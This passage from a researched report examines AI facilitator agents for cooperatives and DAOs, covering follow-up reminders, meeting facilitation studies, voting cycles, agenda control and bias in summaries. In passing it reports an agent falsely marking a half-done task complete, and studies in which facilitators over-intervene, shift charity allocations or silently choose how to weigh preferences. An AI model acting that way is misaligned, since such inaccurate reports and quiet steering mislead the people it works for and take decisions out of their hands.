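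The agents did much better when the problem was that an expected event had not happened. When they recognised the problem in time, five of the systems together solved 90.7% of these cases, compared with 60.2% of cases that required combining facts from different days. The solution to a missing event was usually to send a request to the institution responsible, which is similar to asking a member about a late task. The cooperative could limit the agent to this simpler work by having ordinary scheduling software start it on each check-in date, so that following up doesn't depend on the model's own notes.

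If AI agents are also doing some of the tasks, the agent that follows up can't assume that their status reports are accurate. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. One possible error is to report the task as completed after moving the meeting but notifying nobody.

### How many alerts would be false

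Suppose that 20 of the cooperative's 200 tasks are blocked. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 180. It raises 18 correct alerts and 18 false ones, so half of its 36 alerts are false, even though it sounds accurate. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of tasks that are blocked, s is the share of blocked tasks the detector catches and f is the share of other tasks it wrongly flags. Here that is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%.

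The share of false alerts rises as the cooperative gets better at clearing blockers. With only 10 blocked tasks, the same detector would raise 9 correct alerts and 19 false ones, so about two-thirds of its messages would bother someone for no reason.

The members can change the threshold, for example by requiring a longer silence before an alert. In the table below, the 7-day row shows the detector just described, and the other rows are invented to show the trade-off. The last column assumes that the share of alerts people answer equals the share that are real, so if half are false, people answer half.

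| Silence before an alert | Blocked tasks caught | Blocked tasks missed | False alerts | Real share of alerts | Blocked tasks that get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 19 | 1 | 45 | 30% | 5.6 |
| 7 days | 18 | 2 | 18 | 50% | 9.0 |
| 14 days | 12 | 8 | 3 | 80% | 9.6 |
| 30 days | 6 | 14 | 0 | 100% | 6.0 |

On this assumption, the most sensitive setting does worst because people stop reading its reminders. The 14-day setting does slightly better than the 7-day one, but every answer arrives a week later, so 7 days might still be the better choice. The invoice task, for example, would be useless to the client by day 14. A short threshold makes sense for tasks that are due soon or that other work depends on, and a long one for the rest.

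Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better information can reduce both, so it is worth checking the code, the chat and the owner's calendar before sending anything.

### What silence can mean

Even when the agent correctly detects that nothing has happened, the task may not be blocked. The owner may be ill or away. One developer who complained about Nudge wrote "I went on a vacation" and would have liked the system to account for that. Another replied, "I know what I am doing," and a third was waiting for a different pull request.

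A member may also be silent because they disagree with the task. Someone who thinks the invoice export should be replaced rather than repaired may put off the repair without objecting to it. More reminders would press them to do work they believe is a mistake, when the cooperative needs to discuss the export.

A task may also be inactive because its owner has found something more important to do. Under the Holacracy Constitution, people are expected to choose whichever next-action would add the most value, so a task may rightly sit untouched for a month. The record would look the same if the owner had forgotten it.

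The agent can't tell from outside why a task has no recent updates, so its first message should ask the person and make it easy to answer honestly that they are waiting for someone, busy with something more important, away until a certain date, not convinced the task is right, or already finished. It doesn't need to know why someone is away and shouldn't ask. If the person doesn't answer, the agent should record "no reply" rather than "late" or "refused", especially since members could later use these records to judge one another.

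### Escalation without a manager

In a holacracy, an unanswered reminder goes to the role with the relevant accountability and then to the circle's meeting, whereas in a firm it eventually goes to the boss.

The Holacracy Constitution requires members to answer questions about stalled work from people who fill roles, so an agent without a role can't demand an answer. The agent should write on behalf of a named member whose work depends on the task, with that member's consent. This also filters out pointless reminders, because a question nobody wants to put their name to can probably wait. Members must generally deal with such messages before their own work, though they may save them up and answer several at once. They have to reply promptly, but they don't have to finish the task promptly.

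If the owner of the invoice task doesn't reply, the agent can ask anyone else who fills the same role. If the role is empty because its holder has left, the agent can ask the Circle Lead, who automatically fills the role until someone else takes over.

The next step is the circle's tactical meeting, where a participant has to raise the item and make the request for a role they represent. The agent can give that person the task's history and remind them before the meeting, but it can't make the request itself. If two roles disagree about priorities, the Circle Lead decides. The Circle Lead can also remove someone from a role, which is the closest thing a holacracy has to a sanction from a boss. If the obstacle is outside the circle, an elected Circle Rep can take it to the wider circle.

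In urgent cases, the Constitution lets members act outside their roles if they believe this will prevent more trouble than it causes. They can't commit money without authorisation, and they must explain what they did afterwards to anyone seriously affected. On the 13th, a member of the client projects circle could repair the export without waiting for the owner. The agent would tell that member in time that nobody else had repaired it.

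A DAO usually has fewer ways to get a response. The agent can write to whoever received the money and then post in the proposal's forum thread, where delegates will see it. Whether anyone has to answer depends on the proposal. Members can withhold the next payment if the proposal pays in instalments, but they may have little leverage if it paid everything at the start. A facilitator agent might therefore do more good before the vote, by pointing out that a draft proposal lacks a contact person and a date for a progress report.

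## Assisting live meetings

When messages fail to clear a blocked task, the task goes to a meeting, where a facilitator agent can supply the task's history and also help with the discussion. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process interventions from content interventions. Process interventions structure the discussion, for example by keeping time, inviting quiet members to contribute or summarising. Content interventions add the facilitator's own judgement, such as a recommendation. An agent with no authority to decide should make only process interventions. Recent experiments suggest that these can help a group but can also change what it decides, even when the agent recommends nothing.

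### How the agent chooses when to intervene

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, built a facilitator for text chats between three people. It works in two stages, both of which use the model GPT-5:

1. Every 10 seconds, the system checks the chat for new messages.
2. If it finds one, an evaluator scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment. They are a summary, a nudge to a quiet member and a devil's-advocate message that argues for another option.
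3. If no score is above 70, the system sends nothing.
4. Otherwise, a generator writes the highest-scoring message in fewer than 75 words.
5. If somebody posts while the system is working, it drops the draft and starts again from the latest conversation.

The evaluator's instructions describe 60 to 70 as a moderate need and 80 to 100 as a strong one, so a moderate need isn't enough to prompt a message. A summary scores higher when people repeat themselves or discuss several things at once. A nudge scores higher when someone hasn't posted in the last eight to ten lines, and a devil's-advocate message scores higher when all three participants agree quickly without considering alternatives. All scores drop if the discussion has just started or the facilitator has recently sent the same kind of message.

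Córdova and colleagues wrote these rules in ordinary English and adjusted the threshold on pilot conversations. The invented cooperative could do the same, and its members could read the rules before agreeing to them.

### A hiring decision with scattered facts

The researchers tested the facilitator on 138 groups of three strangers, who had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. This was a hidden-profile task, in which each member has only some of the facts and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. Groups often fail at such tasks because they spend their time discussing facts everyone already knows.

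Each candidate had ratings on ten attributes, and participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw four of the attributes, and each participant also saw two that were hidden from the others. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each person could see.

| Who sees the ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
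| Participant 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Participant 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Participant 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each participant therefore started with a different favourite, and only the combined facts pointed to A. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) were correct. With a facilitator, 26 of 46 (56.5%) were correct, whether it wrote to each member privately or to the whole group.

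The two versions seem to have helped in different ways. Groups with a shared facilitator disclosed an average of 2.3 private facts about candidate A, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Groups with private help did not disclose significantly more, but they repeated commonly known facts about half as often, after adjusting for how much they discussed.

Participants preferred the shared version and rated it higher on all eight survey questions, significantly so on seven. One person who received private messages disliked that the model "had different responses for every group member". Private messages suit reminders about late tasks, but during a group decision they prevent members from checking what the agent has told everyone else.

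The facilitator did not know any candidate's ratings until members mentioned them. But the shared version's instructions listed who held which type of information, for example that one participant knew about mentorship and teaching. In a real meeting, an agent would have to work out who knows what. The cooperative's role records could help, since they show who is likely to know about billing or cash flow.

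The summaries also counted the exceptional ratings mentioned for each candidate, which was the rule participants had to apply. Real hiring committees rarely have such a rule, so someone has to decide whether teaching matters as much as funding. A tally gives them equal weight, even if the agent never comments on their importance.

Facilitated groups also sent nearly 60% more messages supporting a choice and more often voted unanimously for a candidate, right or wrong. Because only unanimous groups could count as correct, part of the improvement may have come from a stronger push towards agreement rather than better use of the facts.

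### More facts but no better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues ran a larger hidden-profile experiment with less encouraging results. They gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message asking them to share what they knew, some had another participant as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o in that role, which sent a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

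Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of unfacilitated groups and 47% of human-facilitated groups. One likely reason is that GPT-4o called on people by name in 68% of its messages, while the human facilitators, who had no professional training, did so in 25%. Some participants welcomed being called on, but one wrote that "it singled me out".

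The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Of the groups with GPT-4o, 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also scored each city on the facts a group had mentioned, counting a favourable fact as one point and an unfavourable fact as minus one. The best city scored highest in 63% of the GPT-4o groups, but many of these groups chose another city, so a lack of information doesn't explain most of the failures.

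### Dividing money between charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision with no correct answer. The researchers put 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice, in groups of three. Each group held three five-minute discussions about how to divide money among three charities, with different charities each time. Members chose their own split before and after each discussion. The researchers then donated $7,200 according to the final splits, giving more weight to groups that agreed more closely.

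The main comparison involved 675 of the participants and used two facilitators built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One summarised the discussion, and the other asked questions when it found problems such as uneven participation or hasty agreement. Every group also had a round without a facilitator.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. On a 100-point scale, consensus rose by 28.9 points during discussions without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the questioner. More than half of the unfacilitated discussions ended with full agreement, so there was little left to improve.

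The facilitators did change where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioner than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. For a charity that would otherwise get a third of the money, 5.5 points is about a sixth of its share. Both facilitators were told to stay neutral, and the summariser was also told not to suggest amounts.

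After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggested that the facilitators influenced the groups by repeating participants' proposals. If one member proposed an unusual split and the facilitator restated it, that split could become the starting point for the group's discussion. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because the larger shift came from the facilitator that wasn't designed to summarise. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

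Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but speaking turns were divided among members about as unequally as before. Average ratings for feeling heard were 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with each of the two facilitators. The sense of inclusion came up when people explained why they liked the facilitators, and Parisi and colleagues call it an "illusion of inclusion". The cooperative would learn more about whether the agent makes meetings fairer by counting each member's turns than by asking members.

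### Decisions about facts and decisions about values

| | Hiring task | City task | Charity task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 138 of three | 281 of five | 293 of three |
| Information | Divided between members | Divided between members | The same for everyone |
| Starting preferences | Each member's facts favoured a different candidate | Everyone's facts favoured the same wrong city | Members' own views of the causes |
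| When the model intervened | When a score passed 70 | Every 90 seconds and on request | When the model judged it useful |
| Effect on the decision | More correct choices | No significant change | No more agreement, but some money moved |

The hiring and charity results are compatible because the groups faced different kinds of problems. In the hiring task, one member could reveal a fact that showed everyone why A was the best candidate. Repeating that fact in a summary helped the group towards an answer that the researchers could check. In the charity task, no missing fact could settle whether women's rights mattered more than clean oceans. When a facilitator repeated one member's proposed split, it gave that member's preference extra weight, and nobody could say whether the resulting split was better or worse.

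The city task shows that facilitation can fail even when a task has a correct answer. Its participants all leaned towards the same wrong city, so the discussion gave them little reason to doubt it. The best city was also best only if every fact counted equally, whereas participants in the hiring task knew exactly how to compare the candidates. Córdova and colleagues credit their success partly to better timing and to the devil's-advocate messages. They may be right, but they did not test a facilitator with a fixed timer on the same task, and they used a newer model than GPT-4o.

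In the cooperative, choosing a replacement for the billing software is partly a hidden-profile problem. Finance knows the tax requirements, client projects knows what clients complain about, and infrastructure knows which systems the software must connect to. An agent could help by asking each circle for its facts and listing them. Deciding whether to spend a surplus on training or add it to the reserves is mostly about values, as are many treasury decisions in DAOs. For such decisions, the agent could collect every member's preferred split before the discussion and show them all together, instead of repeating whichever one it noticed. This might reduce the steering that Parisi and colleagues found, though they did not test it.

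Most real decisions mix the two. Even when choosing software, members have to judge how much a lower price is worth compared with fewer complaints, and they can't settle that from a list of facts alone.

### Intervening too often

A facilitator can also do harm by interrupting. In the city task, GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators, and participants found the model more distracting. In the charity study's smaller comparison, which gave three models only brief instructions, two of the models wrote roughly five times as many words as the three participants combined.

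Telling a model to keep its turns short narrows the gap in length between its turns and a human facilitator's. In *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings*, Khan, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Llama 3.1 8B to write one to three sentences at each of 199 points in recorded design meetings. Its turns averaged 38.5 words, compared with 23.5 for the human project managers at the same points.

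Getting a model to recognise when to say nothing is harder. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) showed excerpts from online and spoken discussions to ten social scientists and six open models, and asked whether a facilitator should step in. Most of the experts usually preferred to leave the discussion alone. The models favoured intervening much more often, especially to praise or encourage people. In 36 cases, not one expert agreed with the majority of the models. The clearest of these were conversations in which people were telling stories or exchanging views and a facilitator had nothing to fix.

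*Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025) reports the same pattern in simulated discussions, where AI facilitators intervened at nearly every opportunity despite instructions to act only when necessary.

These results don't prove that every model talks too much. The open models in the expert comparison were old by 2026 standards, and some of them almost never predicted an intervention when Tsirmpas and colleagues tested them separately on predicting when a real facilitator had spoken. A small classifier trained on past discussions was more consistent than the language models, though still not very accurate. The cooperative should therefore test its agent on transcripts of a few past meetings and adjust the threshold before using it live.

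A model can also learn when not to intervene. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a model study hundreds of facilitated conversations, along with participants' feedback, and write its own rules for when and how to intervene. A second model compared the messages that each version of the rules produced with those from the previous version. The final 53 rules included staying silent during rapid exchanges, waiting after one member asks another a question, and not reopening agreements the group has already made. They also favoured questions over numerical templates that might anchor the group, a danger that appeared in the charity study.

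In live use with 154 new groups, the facilitator that followed these rules took 24.7% fewer turns and used 29% fewer words than facilitators with instructions written by experts. Participants reported less friction (1.42 versus 1.60 on a five-point scale) and felt slightly more comfortable speaking. The groups' results did not improve. In a negotiation task, the share of groups that agreed on a valid division of money fell from 84.6% to 76.8%. The drop was not statistically significant, but the quieter facilitator may have missed moments when groups needed help. The two kinds of facilitator also worked with different people at different times, so some of the differences may come from the groups.

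### The Facilitator's steps in a governance meeting

Holacracy already has rules for some of the problems these experiments address. Everyone gets a turn in a governance meeting, so nudging quiet members is less useful. A devil's-advocate message doesn't fit well either, because members can object only on behalf of roles they represent. Even a helpful summary would break the rules if it interrupted someone else's turn.

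The Holacracy Constitution requires the human Facilitator to lead the meeting through the following steps. The last column suggests which parts a facilitator agent could take over.

| Step | The Facilitator's work | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Check-in round | Gives each person a turn and allows no responses | Show whose turn it is |
| Agenda | Collects short labels for items during the meeting and usually chooses their order | Record the items, but not choose their order |
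| Present proposal | Keeps any help with drafting focused on the proposer's tension | Display the text |
| Clarifying questions | Stops opinions and discussion | Flag a question that sounds like an opinion |
| Reaction round | Gives everyone except the proposer a turn and stops interruptions | Keep the order of speakers |
| Option to clarify | Lets the proposer respond and amend the proposal | Show what has changed in the text |
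| Objection round | Asks each person for concerns and tests whether they count | Keep the order and record each concern |
| Integration | Leads the search for an amendment that resolves each objection | Track which objections remain open |
| Closing round | Gives each person a turn and allows no responses | Show whose turn it is |

The group repeats the six steps from proposal to integration for each item, except elections, which have their own procedure. After integration, the group returns to the objection round with the amended proposal.

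Turn-taking suits an agent because the rules are clear and mistakes are easy to notice. If the agent skips someone in the reaction round, that person can say so. Telling questions from opinions takes more judgement. "Wouldn't that delay every release?" is worded as a question but expresses a concern, so the agent could point it out and let the Facilitator decide whether to stop it. A person should also decide the order of agenda items, since it can affect the result.

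In a tactical meeting, the Facilitator may cut off an item that has used its share of the time. The agent can announce that the time is up, but a person should decide whether to end the discussion, because ending it may leave a member's request unanswered.

Members can also process proposals in writing between meetings. A written proposal normally passes once every member confirms that they have no objections, and the agent can track who has not replied. If a circle has set a time limit, anyone who misses it counts as having no objection. A reminder shortly before the limit could keep a member from accepting a change by accident.

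### Testing an objection

Testing objections is a different sort of work from keeping turns, because it can determine whether a proposal passes. The Constitution counts a concern as an objection only if the person raising it can give a reasonable argument for each of four points:

1. The proposal would make the circle less able to do its work.
2. It would limit the objector in a role they represent.
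3. It would create a new problem, not merely leave an existing one in place.
4. The harm would certainly follow, or it might follow too quickly for the circle to adapt.

A proposal that would break the Constitution is always open to objection, whatever the answers to these questions.

The Holacracy Constitution limits the test to whether the member has "presented arguments for each criteria using logical reasoning". A Facilitator cannot reject an argument for being inaccurate or unimportant.

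Suppose a member of the cooperative's product circle proposes a ban on Friday software releases. The member responsible for client support objects that a client with a broken invoice export would have to wait until Monday for a fix. This argument covers all four points: the circle would serve clients less well, the support role could not get urgent repairs out, the ban would cause the delay, and the client could lose a weekend's work before the circle had time to change the policy.

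A facilitator agent with access to the release records might find that the circle made only one urgent Friday repair last year. The figure is useful, but rejecting the objection because of it would mean judging the objection's accuracy or importance, which the Constitution forbids. The agent should not mention the figure during the objection round, when only the objector may respond. It could provide it during integration, when the members might agree to ban routine Friday releases and allow urgent repairs.

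There is a reasonable case for letting an agent run the test, since the criteria are fixed, the test concerns the form of an argument, and an agent has no personal stake in whether releases happen on Fridays. It might be more even-handed than a Facilitator who is friends with the proposer. But wrongly rejecting an objection can be enough to let a proposal pass, and the experiments described here did not measure how reliably models judge objections. A fluent speaker can also produce four tidy arguments for a weak concern, while a less confident member may struggle to explain a serious one.

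The agent could help with this last problem by asking the objector the four questions and recording the answers in the objector's own words. The human Facilitator would then rule on the answers. If the agent also helped improve the wording, the objector should confirm that the argument was still theirs.

Other parts of the Facilitator's work depend on judging people's motives. The Facilitator must drop an objection if they believe the objector is not trying in good faith to find a solution, and a proposal if they believe the proposer is not answering questions in good faith. A transcript is weak evidence of bad faith, because short answers may come from someone who is obstructing the meeting or from someone who is tired or has already explained the point twice.

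The Facilitator's powers can also grow during a dispute. If the members cannot settle a proposal after a reasonable effort, the Facilitator may declare a "Process Breakdown" and gain the authority to judge the logic and relevance of the arguments for proposals and objections. An agent appointed as Facilitator to keep turns and time would gain that authority too.

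## How summaries and agendas influence a vote

An agent that never votes and holds no role can still settle what a group decides if it chooses the order of the votes. Suppose three members of the cooperative have to pick one use for a surplus: training (A), reserves (B) or new billing software (C). They rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
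| Member 1 | A | B | C |
| Member 2 | B | C | A |
| Member 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a voting cycle, because whichever option the members pick, a majority would prefer another. A facilitator agent holds a vote between two of the options, then a vote between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
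|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option introduced last wins every time. If an agent with no opinion about the surplus introduced the options in alphabetical order, the cooperative would end up with new billing software.

Members who know the order in advance can vote tactically, but the order still decides the result. If C comes last, member 1 can foresee that A would lose to C, and so votes for B in the first round. B beats A in that round and then beats C. An agent that accounted for tactical voting could still get any of the three results by choosing the order.

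A fourth option can make the outcome worse for everyone. Let D be the same training course from a more expensive provider, which all three members rank just below A. If the agent takes the options in the order A, C, B, D, then C beats A, B beats C, and D beats B, because members 1 and 3 prefer the more expensive course to reserves. The cooperative buys D, although every member would rather have A.

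### McKelvey's theorem and its limits

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that the same thing can happen with a whole range of options. In the theorem, each option is a point in a space with at least two dimensions, such as the amounts spent on training and on reserves. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Voters compare two options at a time and always vote for the one they prefer, and the majority decides.

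Under these assumptions, there is almost never an unbeatable option. Without one, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) replaced the assumption about distance with much weaker ones and found that agendas could still reach almost any outcome, including ones that every voter likes less than some alternative.

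In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out that the theorem gives a chairperson control over the outcome only if the chairperson knows how everyone will vote and voters are willing to switch for tiny improvements. Even then, moving the group far from the centre of its members' views can take an impractical number of votes, or proposals that swing wildly from one side to the other. Moving the group becomes harder the closer its members' preferences are to having a common centre.

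An AI agent weakens the first of these limits. A human chair rarely knows what 30 people think about every option, but a facilitator agent that reads all their messages might make a good guess. It could also easily draft 40 slightly different proposals, but members would probably notice if they had to vote on all of them.

Voting rules can impose firmer limits. If the existing arrangement always enters the voting last, any replacement must beat it directly. In the cooperative's example, if A were the existing arrangement and came last, D could never win. Announcing the whole order beforehand also helps when members know each other's preferences. With the order A, C, B, D, members who looked ahead would end up with C instead of D.

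Cycles may also be uncommon. If three people rank three options at random, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and only 12, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. Real preferences aren't random, and when everyone judges the options on a single scale, such as cost, and prefers those nearer their own ideal, a cycle cannot occur. Scholars still disagree about how often cycles arise in practice. Ingham (2013) thinks the case that cycles aren't a regular problem is overstated, and finds no solid evidence that deliberation solves the problem.

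Members can often change the agenda too. In a meeting, they can ask for a different order. In a DAO, a member with enough support can submit a rival proposal, but at Arbitrum that would start another process lasting about five weeks.

### The flying club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried agenda-setting on a real decision. They belonged to a large flying club that was meeting to vote on the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet. They helped design the agenda and got the fleet they wanted.

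A decision like this is open to agenda-setting because it has several parts. In *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, Levine and Plott observe that groups with many alternatives often narrow them down before choosing among the rest. A club might vote on the number of planes before it votes on the models. Each vote rules out some fleets, and members whose favourite is gone must choose from those left. If the cooperative asks "Should we spend the surplus or save it?" before asking what to buy, it could rule out reserves even if they would have beaten the eventual purchase in a direct vote.

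One meeting can't show that the agenda determined the outcome, since the club might have chosen the same fleet anyway. Levine and Plott then ran experiments with committees in a laboratory. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that within a range of circumstances it seems "possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda". It adds that nobody yet knew how wide that range was or exactly what principles the influence depended on.

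### The list of options and the default

Leaving an option off the list can change the result as much as changing the order. In the three-way cycle, A loses only to C, so if an agent left out C by mistake, the surplus would go to training. Nobody would have voted against the billing software, and the record of the vote would look normal.

A fixed list of topics can have the same effect at an earlier stage, when an agent sorts members' comments before anyone drafts a proposal. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 4,322 responses to a European Union consultation on online consumer protection. They gave it seven categories but let it add others. A fixed list would have missed about 11% of the topics it recorded, including age verification and digital ownership, because they fell outside the seven.

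When members vote on a single proposal, much depends on what happens if it fails. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, modelled a setter who puts one budget to a yes-or-no vote. Call the default budget q and the proposal p, and let m be the budget that the median voter would like best (half of the others want less and half want more). If voters dislike overspending and underspending equally, the proposal passes when p is closer to m than q is:

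|p − m| < |q − m|

Suppose the median member of the cooperative wants to spend $10,000 on training. A majority will accept anything up to almost $14,000 if rejection means keeping last year's $6,000, and up to almost $20,000 if rejection means no training at all. If an agent writes "if this fails, the budget is zero" because the template has a blank to fill, it raises the largest budget that could pass by $6,000.

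### What a summary leaves out

Many members will read the agent's summary instead of the discussion, so what it omits can affect the vote as much as the list of options does. In an experiment reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search pages about debated health issues, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Seeing a summary moved people's attitudes towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with seeing none, a small but clear effect. Support for related policies, the measure closest to a vote, moved significantly only after summaries that stressed harms.

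Xu and colleagues used deliberately one-sided summaries. A facilitator agent would normally be told to be neutral, but it can still give some members' views less space than others. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this with 18 models and two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. For each question, the models summarised 1,000 written opinions, and a separate model trained on human ratings scored from 0 to 1 how well the summaries covered each opinion.

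Opinions from people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that were unusual in content also scored lower for most models, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Fewer than one in ten of these people belonged to both groups. The scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But randomly chosen groups differed by no more than 0.002, which suggests that the bias is real.

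Speaking order can also matter. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech. Two Claude models represented early speakers best, while the small models Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favoured the last speakers and left out many from the middle. GPT-5 mostly avoided the problem. The summaries also tended to represent speakers of languages other than English less accurately, and left-of-centre parties more accurately.

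The study with 18 models found that the order of the opinions had no meaningful effect. The two results may differ because a parliamentary summary has to link each argument to a named speaker, while a summary of survey answers only has to include the argument somewhere. Minutes of the cooperative's meetings would be more like parliamentary summaries.

Having the models summarise each speech separately, under headings such as position, argument and proposal, then combine the material under each heading and write the final summary from that, reduced the order bias. The differences between languages and parties remained. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not reduce the order bias.

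Summaries don't always favour the majority. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts a statement a group might agree on and revises it after members criticise it. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised drafts gave minority views more weight than that. A group might want to give its minority extra weight, but it should decide to do so openly.

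Live facilitation can also shift a decision. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, some charities' shares changed, although overall agreement did not improve.

### Choosing how to combine preferences

An agent asked to find "the option that suits everyone best" has to decide what that means. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three models two people's ratings of five options. One common rule picks the option with the highest total rating, r₁ + r₂. Another looks at the lower of each option's two ratings, min(r₁, r₂), and picks the option where it is highest. In one case, an option rated 1 and 9 had the highest total, while an option rated 4 and 4 had the highest minimum.

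The models applied either rule perfectly when told which one to use. When the request didn't specify a rule and the two rules gave different results, the models still recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases. Their choices were also unstable. Given artificial ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest total in 95.5% of its recommendations, but with real film ratings it did so in only 55.6%. When Du repeated an identical request, the recommendation changed in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

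A short instruction almost eliminated this behaviour. When users told the models to consult them rather than decide how to trade off their preferences, the models recommended an option in only one of 3,600 cases. In nearly all the rest, they explained which option each approach would favour and asked users which approach they wanted. When both people had the same favourite, the models still usually made a recommendation, although Qwen 3.6 Plus gave none in about one in six of these cases.

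Du tested only two people at a time, with numerical ratings, and larger groups that argue in words could be harder. But the instruction is easy to add, so the cooperative should put it in the agent's mandate.

### Order in a holacracy

A holacracy's governance meeting adopts a proposal when no valid objection remains, so it can't produce a cycle of majority votes. The order of proposals still matters, because each adopted proposal changes the rules the next one has to fit.

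Suppose the infrastructure circle's members want to ban changes to the billing system in the last week of each month, and the member who handles clients wants a new accountability for correcting invoices within two days. If the ban passes first, someone can object that the new accountability would be impossible to meet for a quarter of the month. If the accountability passes first, the member who now holds it can object to the ban. Either way, the group looks for an amendment, but whoever proposed second has to do most of the adapting.

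Items late in the agenda may also get less time and attention, or wait for the next meeting. An agent that always put the clearest tensions first would favour members who write well. One that put the quickest first would complete many items but keep postponing the difficult ones.

### Ways to limit the influence

A published rule for ordering items is better than leaving the order to the agent's judgement, but members can exploit some rules. If the cooperative votes on options in the order they arrive, a member who expects a cycle can gain an advantage by submitting their option last. A random draw after submissions close prevents this, as long as members can check the draw.

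Choosing the voting order at random prevents anyone from controlling the result, but the result can still be bad. In the three-way cycle, each option would win a third of the time. With the overpriced course added, two of the 24 possible orders would select it, assuming that members don't vote tactically. The cooperative could do better by asking everyone to rank all the options first. Software can then compare every pair and report whether one option beats all the others and whether there is a cycle. If there is a cycle, members would know that no option has a clear claim to win, and they could discuss a compromise or agree on a tie-breaking rule.

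Each line of a summary should link to the messages it is based on. Bertaglia and colleagues required their model to support every topic with an exact quotation, and 99.1% of the quotations matched the source. They also kept a list of the passages missing from the model's input. Links and quotations make invented claims easy to catch, but a summary made entirely of accurate quotations can still leave somebody out. To find omissions, members need to trace each contribution to the place where the summary covers it. The agent could show every member that link for their own comments before the vote.

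Links in a summary only help if people follow them. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that people clicked a link inside Google's AI summaries in just 1% of visits, according to TheWrap's *Google's AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half*. PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* reports that Google called the methodology flawed. Members deciding how to spend their own money may be more careful than people searching the web, but the cooperative shouldn't count on it. It could ask one supporter and one opponent of each proposal to check the summary before everyone else sees it.

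Members also need the right to amend the summary and the agenda. A member whose view is missing could add a sentence in their own words, which the agent may not rewrite. Any member could also add an option or correct the stated default until the list closes. A length limit would keep the summary from repeating the whole discussion. The amendments have to appear before voting starts, because people who have already voted may not read the summary again.

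## Reading proposals and casting votes in DAOs

An agent that summarises a DAO's proposals could also check their code, draft new ones, recommend how to vote or cast the votes itself. Each of these jobs gives the agent more authority and makes its mistakes harder to undo. A member who doubts a summary can read the original proposal, but if a mistaken vote releases money from the treasury, the members may be unable to get it back.

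### Sorting and summarising

Large DAOs produce more proposals than most members can read, and many are routine. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs into ten categories. The largest category, technical settings such as how much people can borrow against a token, made up 23.1% of the proposals, and funding requests made up 13.9%. A member who cares mainly about spending could ask an agent for the funding requests and skip most of the rest.

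Filtering proposals by category works only if the labels are right. A proposal to change a technical setting may also pay the team that makes the change, and a member using the filter would miss the payment. The agent should flag any transfer of money, whatever the proposal's main subject.

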